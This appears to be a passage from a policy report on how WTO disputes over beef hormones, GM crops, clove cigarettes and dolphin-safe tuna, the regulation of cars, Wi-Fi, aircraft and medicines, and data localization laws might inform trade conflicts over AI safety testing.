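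The two sides eventually settled by trading beef from untreated cattle instead. In 2009 the EU opened a duty-free quota for it, and the United States began dropping its tariffs. Australia, Uruguay and Argentina then filled much of the quota, so in December 2016 the United States threatened tariffs again. USTR's *United States and European Union Sign Breakthrough Agreement on U.S. Beef Access* (2019) announced a quota for American ranchers alone, rising over seven years to 35,000 tonnes, worth about $420 million. Canada had already settled through its own trade agreement with the EU, 21 years after it complained, according to Euromeat News' *EU and Canada ended hormone-treated meat dispute after 21 years*. Ranchers who want to sell to Europe raise separate cattle without hormones. In trade talks with the United States in 2025, the European Commission still called its food safety rules a "clear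 red line" (Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025)).

Scientists on both sides read each other's work throughout. The American case relied heavily on European material, including a 1995 EU conference that found no evidence of health risks from natural hormones. In a 2007 review, the EU's food safety agency accepted that red meat is associated with some cancers but said it was unknown whether hormone residues contribute. The United States and the EU had much the same evidence, but the United States concluded that hormone-treated beef was safe, while the EU concluded that its safety had not been shown.

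### Genetically modified crops

Between June 1999 and August 2003 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops. Five member states, including France and Italy, had announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed the halt, and the EU denied to a WTO panel that it existed. The panel ruled in September 2006 that there had been a de facto moratorium, according to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006).

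A WTO panel found that the EU had delayed its approval procedures for genetically modified crops, breaching the SPS Agreement, which requires governments to finish such procedures without undue delay. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU's approval system was lawful. It also ruled against bans in six member states. None of the bans was based on a risk assessment, according to the WTO's one-page case summary, *European Communities*, and the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops favourably.

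Protectionism is harder to find in the dispute over modified crops than in the beef case, partly because European seed companies were waiting for EU approval alongside American ones. The complainants argued that the EU had treated foreign products worse, but the panel answered that fears about modified crops could explain the delays just as well as the products' foreign origin. Howse and Horn (2009) write in *European Communities*, a legal and economic analysis of the ruling, that ethical sensitivities about food and public scepticism about science made the issue unusually charged.

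Canada and Argentina settled in 2009 and 2010 in return for regular talks. The United States did not, so the EU still reports on the case. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published the latest reports in *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). Member states had voted twice on each of six draft approvals, and every vote ended in "no opinion", without a large enough majority for or against. The decision then passes to the Commission, which usually approves the crop, so genetically modified soybeans reach European farms without national ministers having to vote for them.

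Since 2015, EU law has also let member states ban the *growing* of approved genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, including socio-economic ones. A government that wants to protect traditional farmers can now give that as its reason instead of making an unfounded health claim.

### Clove cigarettes

In 2009 the US Congress banned cigarettes with flavours that appeal to young people, such as clove, but exempted menthol. Nearly all the clove cigarettes sold in the US came from Indonesia, while American factories made nearly all the menthol ones. Health campaigners wanted the law, as did Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, which sold menthol brands.

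Indonesia said that more than six million of its people depended on making clove cigarettes, according to Business Week's *Indonesia Fails to Convince WTO on U.S. Clove-Cigarette Ban* (2011). The WTO panel accepted extensive scientific evidence that banning flavours could reduce youth smoking, so it found the U.S. ban no stricter than its aim required. The ban broke the TBT Agreement because it exempted menthol, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* explains. The United States argued that banning menthol would leave millions of addicted adults in withdrawal and create a black market. The appeal judges replied that menthol smokers could switch to ordinary cigarettes, which contain the same nicotine.

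Washington had until July 2013 to ban menthol or readmit cloves, and did neither. It counted a scientific report and a public notice about possible menthol rules as steps towards compliance (*U.S. will comply with WTO decision by moving to ban menthol additives*, from the anti-smoking group ASH). Indonesia asked to retaliate. In USTR's *U.S. Opening Statement* (2014), American lawyers told the arbitrators that no reasonable way of complying would weaken the ban, and that Indonesia was exporting as many cloves to the United States as before.

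In October 2014 Indonesia withdrew its request. The United States kept the ban and promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against Indonesian cigars and cigarillos, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States*. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, said Indonesia dropped the case "in exchange for nothing". The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a menthol ban in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

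Of the four cases, this one gives the clearest sign that domestic producers shaped a safety law, because the exemption is in the statute. But the exemption is stronger evidence of whom the law favoured than of why Congress wrote it that way.

### Dolphin-safe tuna

In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing crews used to catch the tuna by encircling the dolphins with nets. Campaigners organised a boycott, and in 1990 Congress restricted the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught in other ways. American boats had largely stopped encircling dolphins or left the area, but Mexican boats had not. Mexico could still sell its tuna in the United States without the label, but large retailers did not want it.

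According to USTR's *Measures Concerning the Importation, Marketing and Sale of Tuna and Tuna Products*, Mexico argued that the American rule denied its tuna the "dolphin-safe" label even though the tuna met a rival definition agreed by countries in the region. The Appellate Body ruled that this definition was not an international standard, because other countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation.

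Mexico won its challenge to the US dolphin-safe tuna label because the rules treated fisheries unevenly. In the eastern Pacific, an independent observer had to certify that a catch had harmed no dolphins, while American officials required much less of boats elsewhere, although dolphins die in other fisheries too. The judges also treated the label as a compulsory technical regulation because, although tuna could legally be sold without it, nobody could describe tuna as dolphin-safe without meeting the official definition. If a government controlled the phrase "safe AI" in the same way, its voluntary label might also count as a technical regulation.

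The United States had 13 months to comply. In 2013 it tightened the paperwork for other fisheries, but in April 2015 a panel found that the new version still broke WTO rules, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. The United States tightened the rule again in 2016. In April 2017 a WTO arbitrator, working from the 2013 version, valued Mexico's lost trade at $163.2 million a year. Six months later panels found that the 2016 version did not discriminate, a result USTR celebrated. The Appellate Body agreed, and members adopted its report on 11 January 2019, according to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2019*, more than ten years after the dispute began.

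The United States and Mexico cooperated at sea throughout their legal dispute over how canned tuna could be labeled. Both belonged to the regional dolphin agreement, which puts an observer on every large tuna boat, and both used its data. They agreed on the number of dolphin deaths in the fishery, which had fallen from more than 100,000 in 1986 to about 1,000 a year by the time Mexico complained.

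### How judges look for disguised protection

WTO judges do not try to work out legislators' private motives. In a 1996 case about Japanese liquor taxes, the Appellate Body instead looked at the design and structure of the measure.

Under the TBT Agreement, when a rule puts imports at a disadvantage, judges ask whether the disadvantage comes entirely from a distinction that serves a legitimate aim, and whether the government applies that distinction even-handedly. The menthol exemption failed because it spared the domestic product without a good health reason. The tuna label failed until the United States matched its checks to the danger in each fishery. *United States—Measures Concerning the Importation, Marketing and Sale of Tuna* (2017), a journal commentary, notes that the tuna ruling was one of three in 2012 that first interpreted the treaty's main duties, so the case law is fairly young.

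The SPS Agreement has a stricter version of the test. A complainant must show that the country tolerates a much higher risk in a comparable situation, that the difference is arbitrary, and that it results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. In the beef case, the EU banned hormones in cattle but let farmers give piglets carbadox, a feed drug that may cause cancer. The panel inferred that the ban's real aim was to keep out North American beef. The Appellate Body found the difference arbitrary but rejected that inference. The legislative record showed a great deal of genuine anxiety about cancer and drug smuggling, and the EU needed a common rule for its own market because some member states had allowed hormones while others banned them. The EU still lost, because its risk assessment was missing.

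Judges using these methods can catch an exemption for domestic products, but they will miss protectionism in a rule that applies to everyone. Suppose call-centre unions persuade a government to require a fraud test for every customer-service chatbot, domestic or foreign. The rule would probably survive a trade challenge, whatever the unions' motives. If the government exempted chatbots already in use, and most of those were domestic, the exemption would closely resemble the one the United States gave menthol cigarettes when it banned other flavours.

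These rulings contain little direct evidence about whether job losses lead to protectionist safety rules. No judge in the four cases found that the aim was to protect employment. Concern about domestic jobs was documented only in the beef case, where a food scandal would have produced pressure for a ban anyway.

### Why winning changed so little

The American sanctions over beef were worth less than a tenth of one per cent of what the EU sold to the United States that year. They hurt Roquefort producers but had little effect on the EU as a whole. Indonesia could threaten even less. The Cato Institute commentary contrasts its position with that of Canada and Mexico, the two largest buyers of American exports, which were then fighting US rules on origin labels for meat. In December 2015 WTO arbitrators allowed those two countries to retaliate by a combined total of about $1 billion a year,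 and Congress repealed the beef and pork labels within two weeks. Repeal was easier because American meatpackers had always disliked the labels, which concerned where an animal came from and had little to do with safety.

The four cases are also a skewed sample, because governments usually litigate only when talks have failed. Most complaints about safety rules go to WTO committees. *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting* (Whitworth, 2026) reports that most of the 78 issues discussed at the food safety committee's November 2026 meeting had come up before. Some problems get settled there without publicity, so the litigated cases probably make trade law look less useful than it is. But the number of repeat complaints suggests that talks often fail there too.

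### The WTO without an appeals court

The WTO's Appellate Body still cannot hear cases, because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again. American officials say the judges invented obligations that governments never agreed to, and they have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)).

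Dispute panels still function. At the same meeting, Brazil asked for one to examine American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 per cent under Section 301, the law Washington has threatened to use over EU technology fines. The United States objected, but a defendant can do so only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again. Rulings can also help governments bargain. For example, China and Turkey have postponed the adoption of a July 2026 report on electric cars while they look for a settlement.

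The EU criticises governments that stall a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has no judges, but it has done the same. In November 2025 it appealed a ruling on duties against Indonesian steel, after Indonesia had appealed a ruling that the EU won on raw materials. WTO members also reported in October on eight long-standing rulings that the losing governments had not carried out, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

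Some governments have set up a substitute for the WTO's own appeals process, called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree that arbitrators will hear appeals in disputes between them and that the result is final. According to the EU, by February 2026 it covered 58 WTO members and close to 60 per cent of world trade. The EU, China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and the United Kingdom take part, but the United States, India and Indonesia do not.

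For AI, the outcome would therefore depend on which government complained about which. If China complained that an EU testing rule shut out Chinese models, the two could get a binding decision. If the EU complained about an American rule, the United States could lose before a panel and then block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. Since 2021, EU law has let the Commission retaliate in that situation without WTO permission, but the dispute would then become a tariff war. If the United States were the complainant, it would have little reason to wait for a panel, because Section 301 lets it judge the case itself.

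Reform is moving slowly. Members met informally in October to discuss closing the loophole by making panel reports final. The United States warned the chairman against reports that summarise what members say at these sessions.

### What carries over to AI

A dispute over AI testing would be more like the cigarette and tuna cases than the beef one. The SPS Agreement covers risks from food, pests and disease, so its requirement for a risk assessment would not apply to a chatbot. The TBT Agreement prohibits rules that are stricter than necessary, and available scientific information is only one consideration in judging that. GATS has no general duty to assess risks scientifically. A government could therefore defend an AI test with less scientific evidence than the EU needed in the beef case. Its opponents would do better to argue that the test favours domestic products.

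Countries that challenge discriminatory AI testing rules might win more testing instead of freer trade. The United States ended the tuna dispute by putting new requirements on other fleets, and it could have ended the clove dispute by banning menthol cigarettes too. Similarly, a country that exempted its own AI models from testing could comply by testing them. That would be good for safety, but foreign developers would still need that country's certificate, because a ruling on discrimination does not require a country to accept foreign tests.

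The beef settlement would work less well for AI. A rancher can raise some cattle without hormones and keep treating the rest. An AI developer could also make a separate version of its model for a market with strict rules, but regulators would then learn less about the American version from a safety evaluation of the European one.

Slow rulings are a bigger problem for AI than they were for beef. Canada's beef complaint reached an appeal ruling faster than any of the others, but still took more than 18 months. By then, a developer that releases three versions a year would have replaced the disputed model four times. A country that wins at the WTO can get the rule changed, or retaliate while it remains, but gets no compensation for sales lost during the case. A small foreign supplier could be out of business by the time the case is won.

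Evidence in the older disputes was easy to share because anyone could check it. Laboratories in any country can measure hormone residues, and American officials could read the EU's reviews and criticise them in detail. A government that tests whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon cannot publish the questions, because attackers could learn from them or developers could train their models to pass. The TBT Agreement lets members withhold information that they consider vital to their security. A panel may draw unfavourable conclusions when a government refuses to hand over evidence, but it would still have to judge the fairness of a test it had never seen. If the developer had since updated the model, an outside expert who repeated the test might also get a different result from the regulator's, even if neither had made a mistake.

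The tuna dispute between Mexico and the United States is the most useful precedent. A joint programme had put observers on the boats before the dispute started, so neither country had to trust the other's account of what happened at sea.

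## How rules for cars, wireless networks, aircraft and medicines diverged or converged

Few products become the subject of a WTO panel. Governments mostly either routinely accept each other's approvals or keep requiring their own. Both have happened with cars, wireless networks, aircraft and medicines, long enough ago that the reasons are fairly clear.

### Cars

A European car needs a government's approval before dealers can sell it. The maker submits an example for testing, officials in one country check the results against each rule, and their approval covers every identical car. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation must accept each other's approvals under it. A headlamp that Dutch officials have approved carries the mark E4 in a circle and needs no further test in Italy or Japan. The agreement was European at first but opened to the rest of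 the world in 1995, and Japan, Australia, South Africa and South Korea have since joined.

The United States stayed out. Its car safety law was passed in 1966, the year after the campaigner Ralph Nader published a book accusing American carmakers of neglecting safety. The law relies on self-certification, meaning that manufacturers declare that their cars meet federal standards and no official approves the designs beforehand. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests a sample of cars bought from dealers and can order recalls.

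The UN and American systems for regulating cars would be hard to join even if their technical requirements were identical. The UN agreement requires governments to accept one another's approvals, but the American government doesn't issue any. American law holds the manufacturer responsible for a car's compliance even if a German official has approved it.

American and European car safety requirements also differ. American rules include crash tests with unbelted dummies, because many Americans did not wear seat belts when officials wrote the rules. European crash tests use belted dummies. Since 2005 Europe has also limited how badly the front of a new car design may injure a pedestrian.

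A second agreement, made in 1998, was meant to bring in the United States. Its members write global rules together but do not have to accept each other's approvals. A country that votes for a rule must begin adopting it at home but does not have to finish. The United States voted for a global rule on pedestrian protection in 2008, but NHTSA did not propose an American version until September 2024.

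Most estimates of the cost of differing car rules come from people who want the differences removed. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for Detroit's carmakers, said that adapting one popular American model for Europe took 100 special parts, tests of 33 vehicle systems and $42 million in design and development, and made the car no safer or cleaner. Spread over 100,000 cars, $42 million is $420 each. Over 10,000 cars it is $4,200, which is enough to stop a maker exporting a slow-selling model. In 2009 the consultancy Ecorys estimated for the European Commission that non-tariff barriers of all kinds held back transatlantic car trade about as much as a 26 per cent tariff would. Caroline Freund and Sarah Oliver of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours open trade, calculated in 2015 that common rules would increase that trade by at least 20 per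 cent.

The carmakers' argument depends on the two sets of rules giving about the same protection. Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues tested this in industry-funded research using crash records from Europe and the United States (*Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and U.S. Vehicles*, 2015). Cars built to European rules protected people better in frontal and side crashes, while cars built to American rules did better in rollovers. If each side accepted the other's cars, makers could sell cars with either weakness in both markets.

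Negotiators worked from 2013 to 2016 on a transatlantic trade agreement that would have covered car rules, then gave up. The United States has had more success negotiating with individual countries. A trade agreement that took effect in 2012 let each American carmaker sell up to 25,000 cars a year in South Korea that met American safety standards instead of Korean ones. A 2018 revision doubled the limit, and in November 2025 South Korea agreed to drop it. Japan also promised in 2025 to admit American-certified cars without further tests. The United States did not give either country's rules the same treatment in return.

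The EU's version is mutual, at least as written. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, the two sides wrote that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. The head of the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, said the same day that the EU had "waved the white flag on road safety" (ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads* (2025)). He pointed to automatic emergency braking, which European law already required in new cars and American law did not.

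The EU may not have promised as much as he feared. The European Commission's summary of the deal mentions only "working together on car standards". Kelley Blue Book, an American car-buying guide, said the clause seemed to allow a car legal on one side to be sold on the other, but found the next sentences confusing because they deal with technical cooperation between standards bodies.

The EU has adopted the tariff part of the deal without the clause on car standards. *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards* (Huang, 2026) reported that President Trump had told the EU to finish by 4 July 2026 or face 25 per cent tariffs on cars and car parts. Member states gave final approval on 25 June (The Straits Times, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, 2026) to two regulations that carry out the tariff commitments (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US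 trade tariffs deal*, 2026). By early December, the EU appears to have taken no step to put the recognition of car standards into law. Recognising standards takes more work than changing a tariff rate, because someone has to decide, rule by rule, whether an American requirement, such as a crash test, is as good as the European one.

### Wireless networks

In May 2003 China published two wireless network standards that it planned to make compulsory that December, a date it later moved to June 2004 (Rollins 2004, *WAPI*, an industry lobbyist's account). The standards required a Chinese security protocol called WAPI, which governs how a laptop and a router identify each other and encrypt what they send. The rest of the world used the security built into Wi-Fi.

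China could point to a real security problem, because researchers had broken Wi-Fi's original encryption in 2001. But the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body that writes the Wi-Fi standard, was already working on a replacement called 802.11i, which it approved in June 2004, the month WAPI was due to become compulsory.

The licensing terms made foreign companies doubt that security was the motive. Anyone could download the Wi-Fi specification for free, but WAPI used a secret algorithm. According to Cromer's 2005 law review article, *China's WAPI Policy*, a foreign firm could get the algorithm only by negotiating with one of about two dozen Chinese companies chosen by the government. These potential competitors could charge what they liked or ask for the foreign firm's technology in exchange. Cromer notes that the government could have issued licences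 itself, to everyone on the same terms, and kept whatever security WAPI provided.

Intel announced in March 2004 that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. Three members of the American cabinet wrote to a Chinese vice premier in protest. In April, according to USTR, China agreed to suspend the WAPI requirement indefinitely, revise the standard and take part in the international standards bodies. The dispute lasted less than a year, far shorter than the litigated cases over beef and tuna.

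China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. In separate ISO ballots in March 2006, WAPI got 22 per cent support and 802.11i got 86 per cent, InformationWeek reported. Some members objected that the Chinese group had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed the algorithms. They also worried that it would not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment. The Chinese group blamed a "conspiracy" led by Intel and the IEEE and asked ISO to investigate (InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*). China tried again but withdrew its proposal in 2011.

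China also quietly brought the requirement back at home. According to *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), an American paper for the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, China had never approved a mobile phone that could use Wi-Fi until 2009, so foreign makers had to disable it in the phones they sold there. That year a Chinese ministry began approving Wi-Fi phones on condition that they also supported WAPI, but its officials told the Americans that no written rule contained this condition. The iPhone went on sale in China that October without Wi-Fi, and MacRumors (2010) reported the following spring that regulators had cleared the radio frequencies for a version with WAPI.

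Nobody seems to have estimated what China's WAPI requirement cost. Chinese phone buyers went without Wi-Fi for several years, and manufacturers then added WAPI, a protocol that people rarely use. The phones still work on ordinary Wi-Fi everywhere, so China ended up with an extra requirement on top of the common standard instead of a separate network, probably because Wi-Fi had a head start. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, joined the industry group that promoted WAPI, but its laptops depended on Wi-Fi as much as anyone's.

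The EU and the United States have different radio rules, but each accepts the other's testing bodies. In their August 2025 statement, the EU reaffirmed that American bodies can certify radio equipment, such as routers sold in Europe, against EU requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of a Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies the design of an Airbus. When an airline across the Atlantic buys the aircraft, the regulator there "validates" the certificate, which means establishing that the design meets its own rules while relying largely on the first regulator's work. A 2008 agreement between the EU and the United States set up the present system.

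*Aircraft Certification* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that US and European regulators have largely similar standards and procedures. Both build on standards from a United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, and number their design rules in a similar way. Certifying a new airliner usually takes several years. Officials told GAO that validation, in which one regulator reviews a design the other has already certified, saves them from repeating each other's work where a second review would not improve safety. GAO could not tell whether either regulator's process produces safer aircraft.

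Commercial rivalry did not prevent this cooperation. The United States and the European Union signed the aircraft certification agreement during their WTO dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, which lasted from 2004 to 2021.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the MAX as a modification of an older 737 and had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. GAO found that the FAA's final review does not normally re-examine the engineering behind each finding that a design complies with the rules, whereas EASA's engineers re-examine some of it.

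Within two weeks of the second 737 MAX crash, European and Canadian regulators said they would review Boeing's repairs themselves. Reints (2019), in *Canadian and European Regulators to Certify Boeing 737 Max Changes*, took this break with normal practice as a sign of lost trust in the FAA. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and EASA did so in January 2021. The separate review therefore added about ten weeks to a 20-month grounding for European airlines. It also led Boeing to agree to EASA's request for a further check on the type of sensor that had failed.

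Patrick Ky, who then led EASA, told the European Parliament that his agency had become less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend," he said (Air Freight News). EASA would also scrutinize aircraft from Canada and Brazil more closely. Ky admitted that the closer scrutiny would delay certification, according to Travel Weekly. Two members of Congress worried that Europe's new approach might breach the 2008 agreement, and the FAA's head promised to monitor it closely (AIN's *Dickson* (2021)).

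EASA seems to have relaxed since. In March 2026, seven years after the second crash, its current director, Florian Guillermet, told Reuters that the agencies were "working now as trustful partners". The 2008 agreement stayed in force throughout those years, and the regulators kept exchanging data under it.

Politics has lately become the bigger threat. In January 2026 Trump said he was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada, although he had no direct legal power to do so (ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft*). He wanted Canada to approve several American business jets. After US-Canada trade talks collapsed in August, he claimed that Canada had held back the American maker Gulfstream for ten years to protect its Canadian competitor, which The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026) judged misleading. No mass decertification appears to have followed, and it would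 have hurt American airlines, which fly many Canadian-built regional jets.

### Medicines

Drug rules diverged after the thalidomide disaster. From 1957 companies sold the drug in dozens of countries as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Americans mostly escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Governments then tightened their laws separately, the United States in 1962 and European countries and Japan over the next few years. By the 1980s a company might have to repeat animal studies and even clinical trials for each market.

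Some of the repeated testing was partly protectionist. Japan insisted on trials in Japanese patients, arguing that they might respond differently to drugs, and American trade negotiators treated this as a trade barrier. In 1985 Japan agreed to accept more foreign data, though it still wanted its own studies on some questions, such as the right dose.

In 1990 regulators and drug-industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It now has more than 20 members, including the regulators of China, Brazil and South Korea. Its working groups draft guidelines on what counts as good evidence, the regulators consult on the drafts, and each regulator then brings the agreed text into its own system. Members disagreed early on about how long to test a drug on dogs or other non-rodents. Europe usually required six months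 and the United States twelve, and they settled on nine. Another question was whether foreign trial results applied to Japanese patients. In 1998 ICH agreed that a regulator can ask for a small "bridging" study to test whether foreign results carry over to its local population, without repeating the main trials.

ICH also designed a common application file. Four of its five parts are the same for every regulator and hold the summaries, manufacturing data, animal studies and clinical trials. Each regulator decides what goes in the fifth, which holds local forms and the proposed label.

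Avoiding repeated trials saves a lot of money. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Thomas Moore and colleagues, 2018) puts the median cost of a trial supporting US approval of a new drug at $19 million. Repeating a trial also means giving some patients a placebo to answer a question doctors can already answer.

Regulators found it harder to rely on each other's inspectors. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but the FDA did not finish recognising the inspectorates of all the EU's member states until July 2019.

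### Four explanations for the differences

All four industries had strong domestic producers, so that alone cannot explain why some rules split. Exports seem to matter more. Boeing and Airbus each sell a large share of their aircraft in the other's home market, and both would have to pay for a second full certification. The drug companies, which also sell worldwide, helped to found ICH. The Chinese firms that held WAPI licences were more like the small supplier in the hiring-software example, which could profit from separate regimes. Detroit's carmakers fall somewhere in between. They complain about European rules but earn most of their profits from large pickups sold in North America.

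Whether rules converge depends less on the number of regulators than one might expect. More than 50 countries and the EU belong to the UN car agreement, while the most expensive split in car rules is between only two parties. ICH began with three regions, and four authorities (American, European, Canadian and Brazilian) certify most of the world's passenger jets, so small groups may well find it easier to write the first common rules, and others can join later. But a single government can set different rules even when the rest agree, as China's did for phones.

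The cost of repeating tests explains the pattern better. Drug trials and aircraft certification are extremely expensive to duplicate, and regulators in those fields rely most on work done elsewhere. Adding another protocol to a phone is cheap, and China's requirement to do so survived. Cars don't fit as well, because tests cost European and American makers much the same, yet Europe joined a common system with Japan and not with the United States. The legal form of the rules explains that difference, since Japan had government approvals to exchange and the United States did not. The cost explanation is discouraging for AI, because a safety evaluation usually costs far less than a late-stage drug trial, so developers have less reason to fight for a system that spares them repeat tests.

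Accidents make regulators redo each other's work, but cooperation has sometimes recovered. After thalidomide, regulators had no common system to fall back on and took almost 30 years to set up common rules. Restoring confidence after the 737 MAX crashes took about seven years, and the existing system kept working throughout. Europe's car approvals had a comparable shock in 2015, when American regulators caught Volkswagen using software to cheat emissions tests. One European government's approval had allowed the same engines to be sold in every other member state. The EU kept mutual recognition and gave the Commission power to check cars itself and fine their makers. None of these reactions was protectionist. EASA had good reasons to look harder at Boeing, and it extended the scrutiny to countries that had no part in the crashes.

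### Where jobs came into it

Pressure over jobs is clearest in the case of cars. The United Auto Workers, the main American car union, opposed the first version of the trade agreement with South Korea, then backed it in 2010 after negotiators improved the terms for American cars. Trump's threat of 25 per cent tariffs on European cars reflected the same concern about jobs. In both cases the United States used tariffs or access to its market to get other countries to accept American standards, rather than writing a new crash test to keep foreign cars out.

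Trump's attack on Canadian jets was about the interests of an American manufacturer, and presumably its workers, but he presented it mainly as a complaint about unfair treatment. Critics saw WAPI as an attempt to help particular Chinese companies, and employment hardly came up. Employment does not seem to have mattered much to the founding of ICH either.

Job losses did not produce the split in any of the four technologies. This weakens the case for the fourth link in the chain, in which anger about jobs turns into product or testing rules. The comparison is limited, though, because car and aircraft rules were already decades old when today's trade politics reached them, and governments found it easier to bargain over existing rules than to rewrite them. Governments are still writing the rules for AI, so people who fear for their jobs could influence the first draft.

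### Common evidence, separate decisions

Under the UN car agreement, when one member government approves a headlamp, the others must let it in. ICH members use common evidence, but each regulator still decides for itself whether to allow a drug.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how far apart those decisions can be. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design. In one, patients on a high dose declined more slowly, but in the other the drug showed no benefit. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug, against the advice of its outside experts, because it cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain and the agency thought this would probably help patients. Six months later the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended refusal. Its experts examined the same trials and found no proven link between clearing amyloid and patients getting better. Scans showing swelling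 or bleeding in some patients' brains also worried them.

Disagreements like this are uncommon. Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020). The agencies agreed on 91 per cent at the first decision and 98 per cent in the end. They differed most often because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because the company had given them different clinical data.

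Regulators that share evidence still have to trust whoever collected it. In 2015 the EMA recommended suspending about 700 generic medicines because French inspectors had found falsified heart tracings at GVK Biosciences, an Indian company that had tested the medicines. The FDA inspected the company, found no such problem and left the American versions on sale.

Separate decisions also limit the spread of one regulator's mistake to other countries. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because no treaty bound her to accept a German approval. If American and European regulators had been required to reach the same verdict on Biogen's aducanumab, the drug would have been either sold in Europe or withheld in the United States. Under ICH, each agency followed its own judgement, and Biogen did not have to run its trials twice.

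## Data localization and access to source code

Biogen could send the same trial data on its Alzheimer's drug to American and European regulators, who reached opposite verdicts. AI regulators will often want records that are harder to send abroad, such as the conversations in which a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Many countries now have data localization laws that restrict the export of such records. Trade agreements also limit how far a government may inspect a foreign company's software.

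### Types of localization law

The lightest data localization laws require a company to keep a copy of its data in the country. Sweden's Accounting Act, for example, requires businesses to store their accounting records in Sweden for seven years but lets them keep and analyse other copies abroad. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives this example.

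Some laws also require companies to process data domestically. Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 requires organisations to manage, process and store data inside the country unless the storage technology they need is unavailable there. Del Giovane and colleagues describe the rule as covering all data, although private companies may keep theirs abroad if Indonesian officials can still supervise them.

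The most common laws allow data transfers abroad under certain conditions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data can go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, of which there were fifteen by 2024, according to *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025). For other destinations, a company needs a safeguard such as a standard contract that binds the recipient. China's rules are stricter. Operators of "critical information infrastructure" must store personal information and "important data" in China, and need a government security assessment before they send any abroad. China relaxed some of its transfer rules in March 2024, but foreign firms told officials they still did not understand what counted as important data.

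The strictest laws ban transfers of data abroad. Kazakhstan has prohibited companies from sending personal data abroad since 2016, according to the OECD. In the United States, a 2025 Justice Department rule limits bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026).

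*Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) contains the most recent scholarly count, which covers 146 countries in 2023.

| Type of measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Transfer allowed on conditions | 141 |
| Transfer banned, or processing only at home | 106 |
| Copy stored at home | 44 |
| Use or construction of particular data centres or servers in the country | 18 |

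They combine transfer bans with home-processing rules because the two have nearly the same effect. Without the conditional regimes, their total is 168. Del Giovane and colleagues found only 96 measures, in 40 countries, in early 2023, because they counted only explicit requirements to store or process data at home. ITIF (2021) had counted 144 in 62 countries using a wider definition. All these totals give a rule about gambling records the same weight as one about everyone's personal data, so they show the direction of policy better than its severity.

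Data regulation is increasing. Ferracane and colleagues found a marked increase in restrictions since 2010, and the OECD counted 44 countries that introduced or revised rules on data transfers between 2014 and 2025. Some of those countries, including South Korea, made transfers easier.

### Whether jobs are a motive

Governments rarely cite jobs as a reason for data localization. Del Giovane and colleagues list five common reasons: privacy, regulators' access to records, national security, data security and the growth of domestic digital industry. The World Bank names privacy, cybersecurity and digital sovereignty. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, adds taxation and competition in AI.

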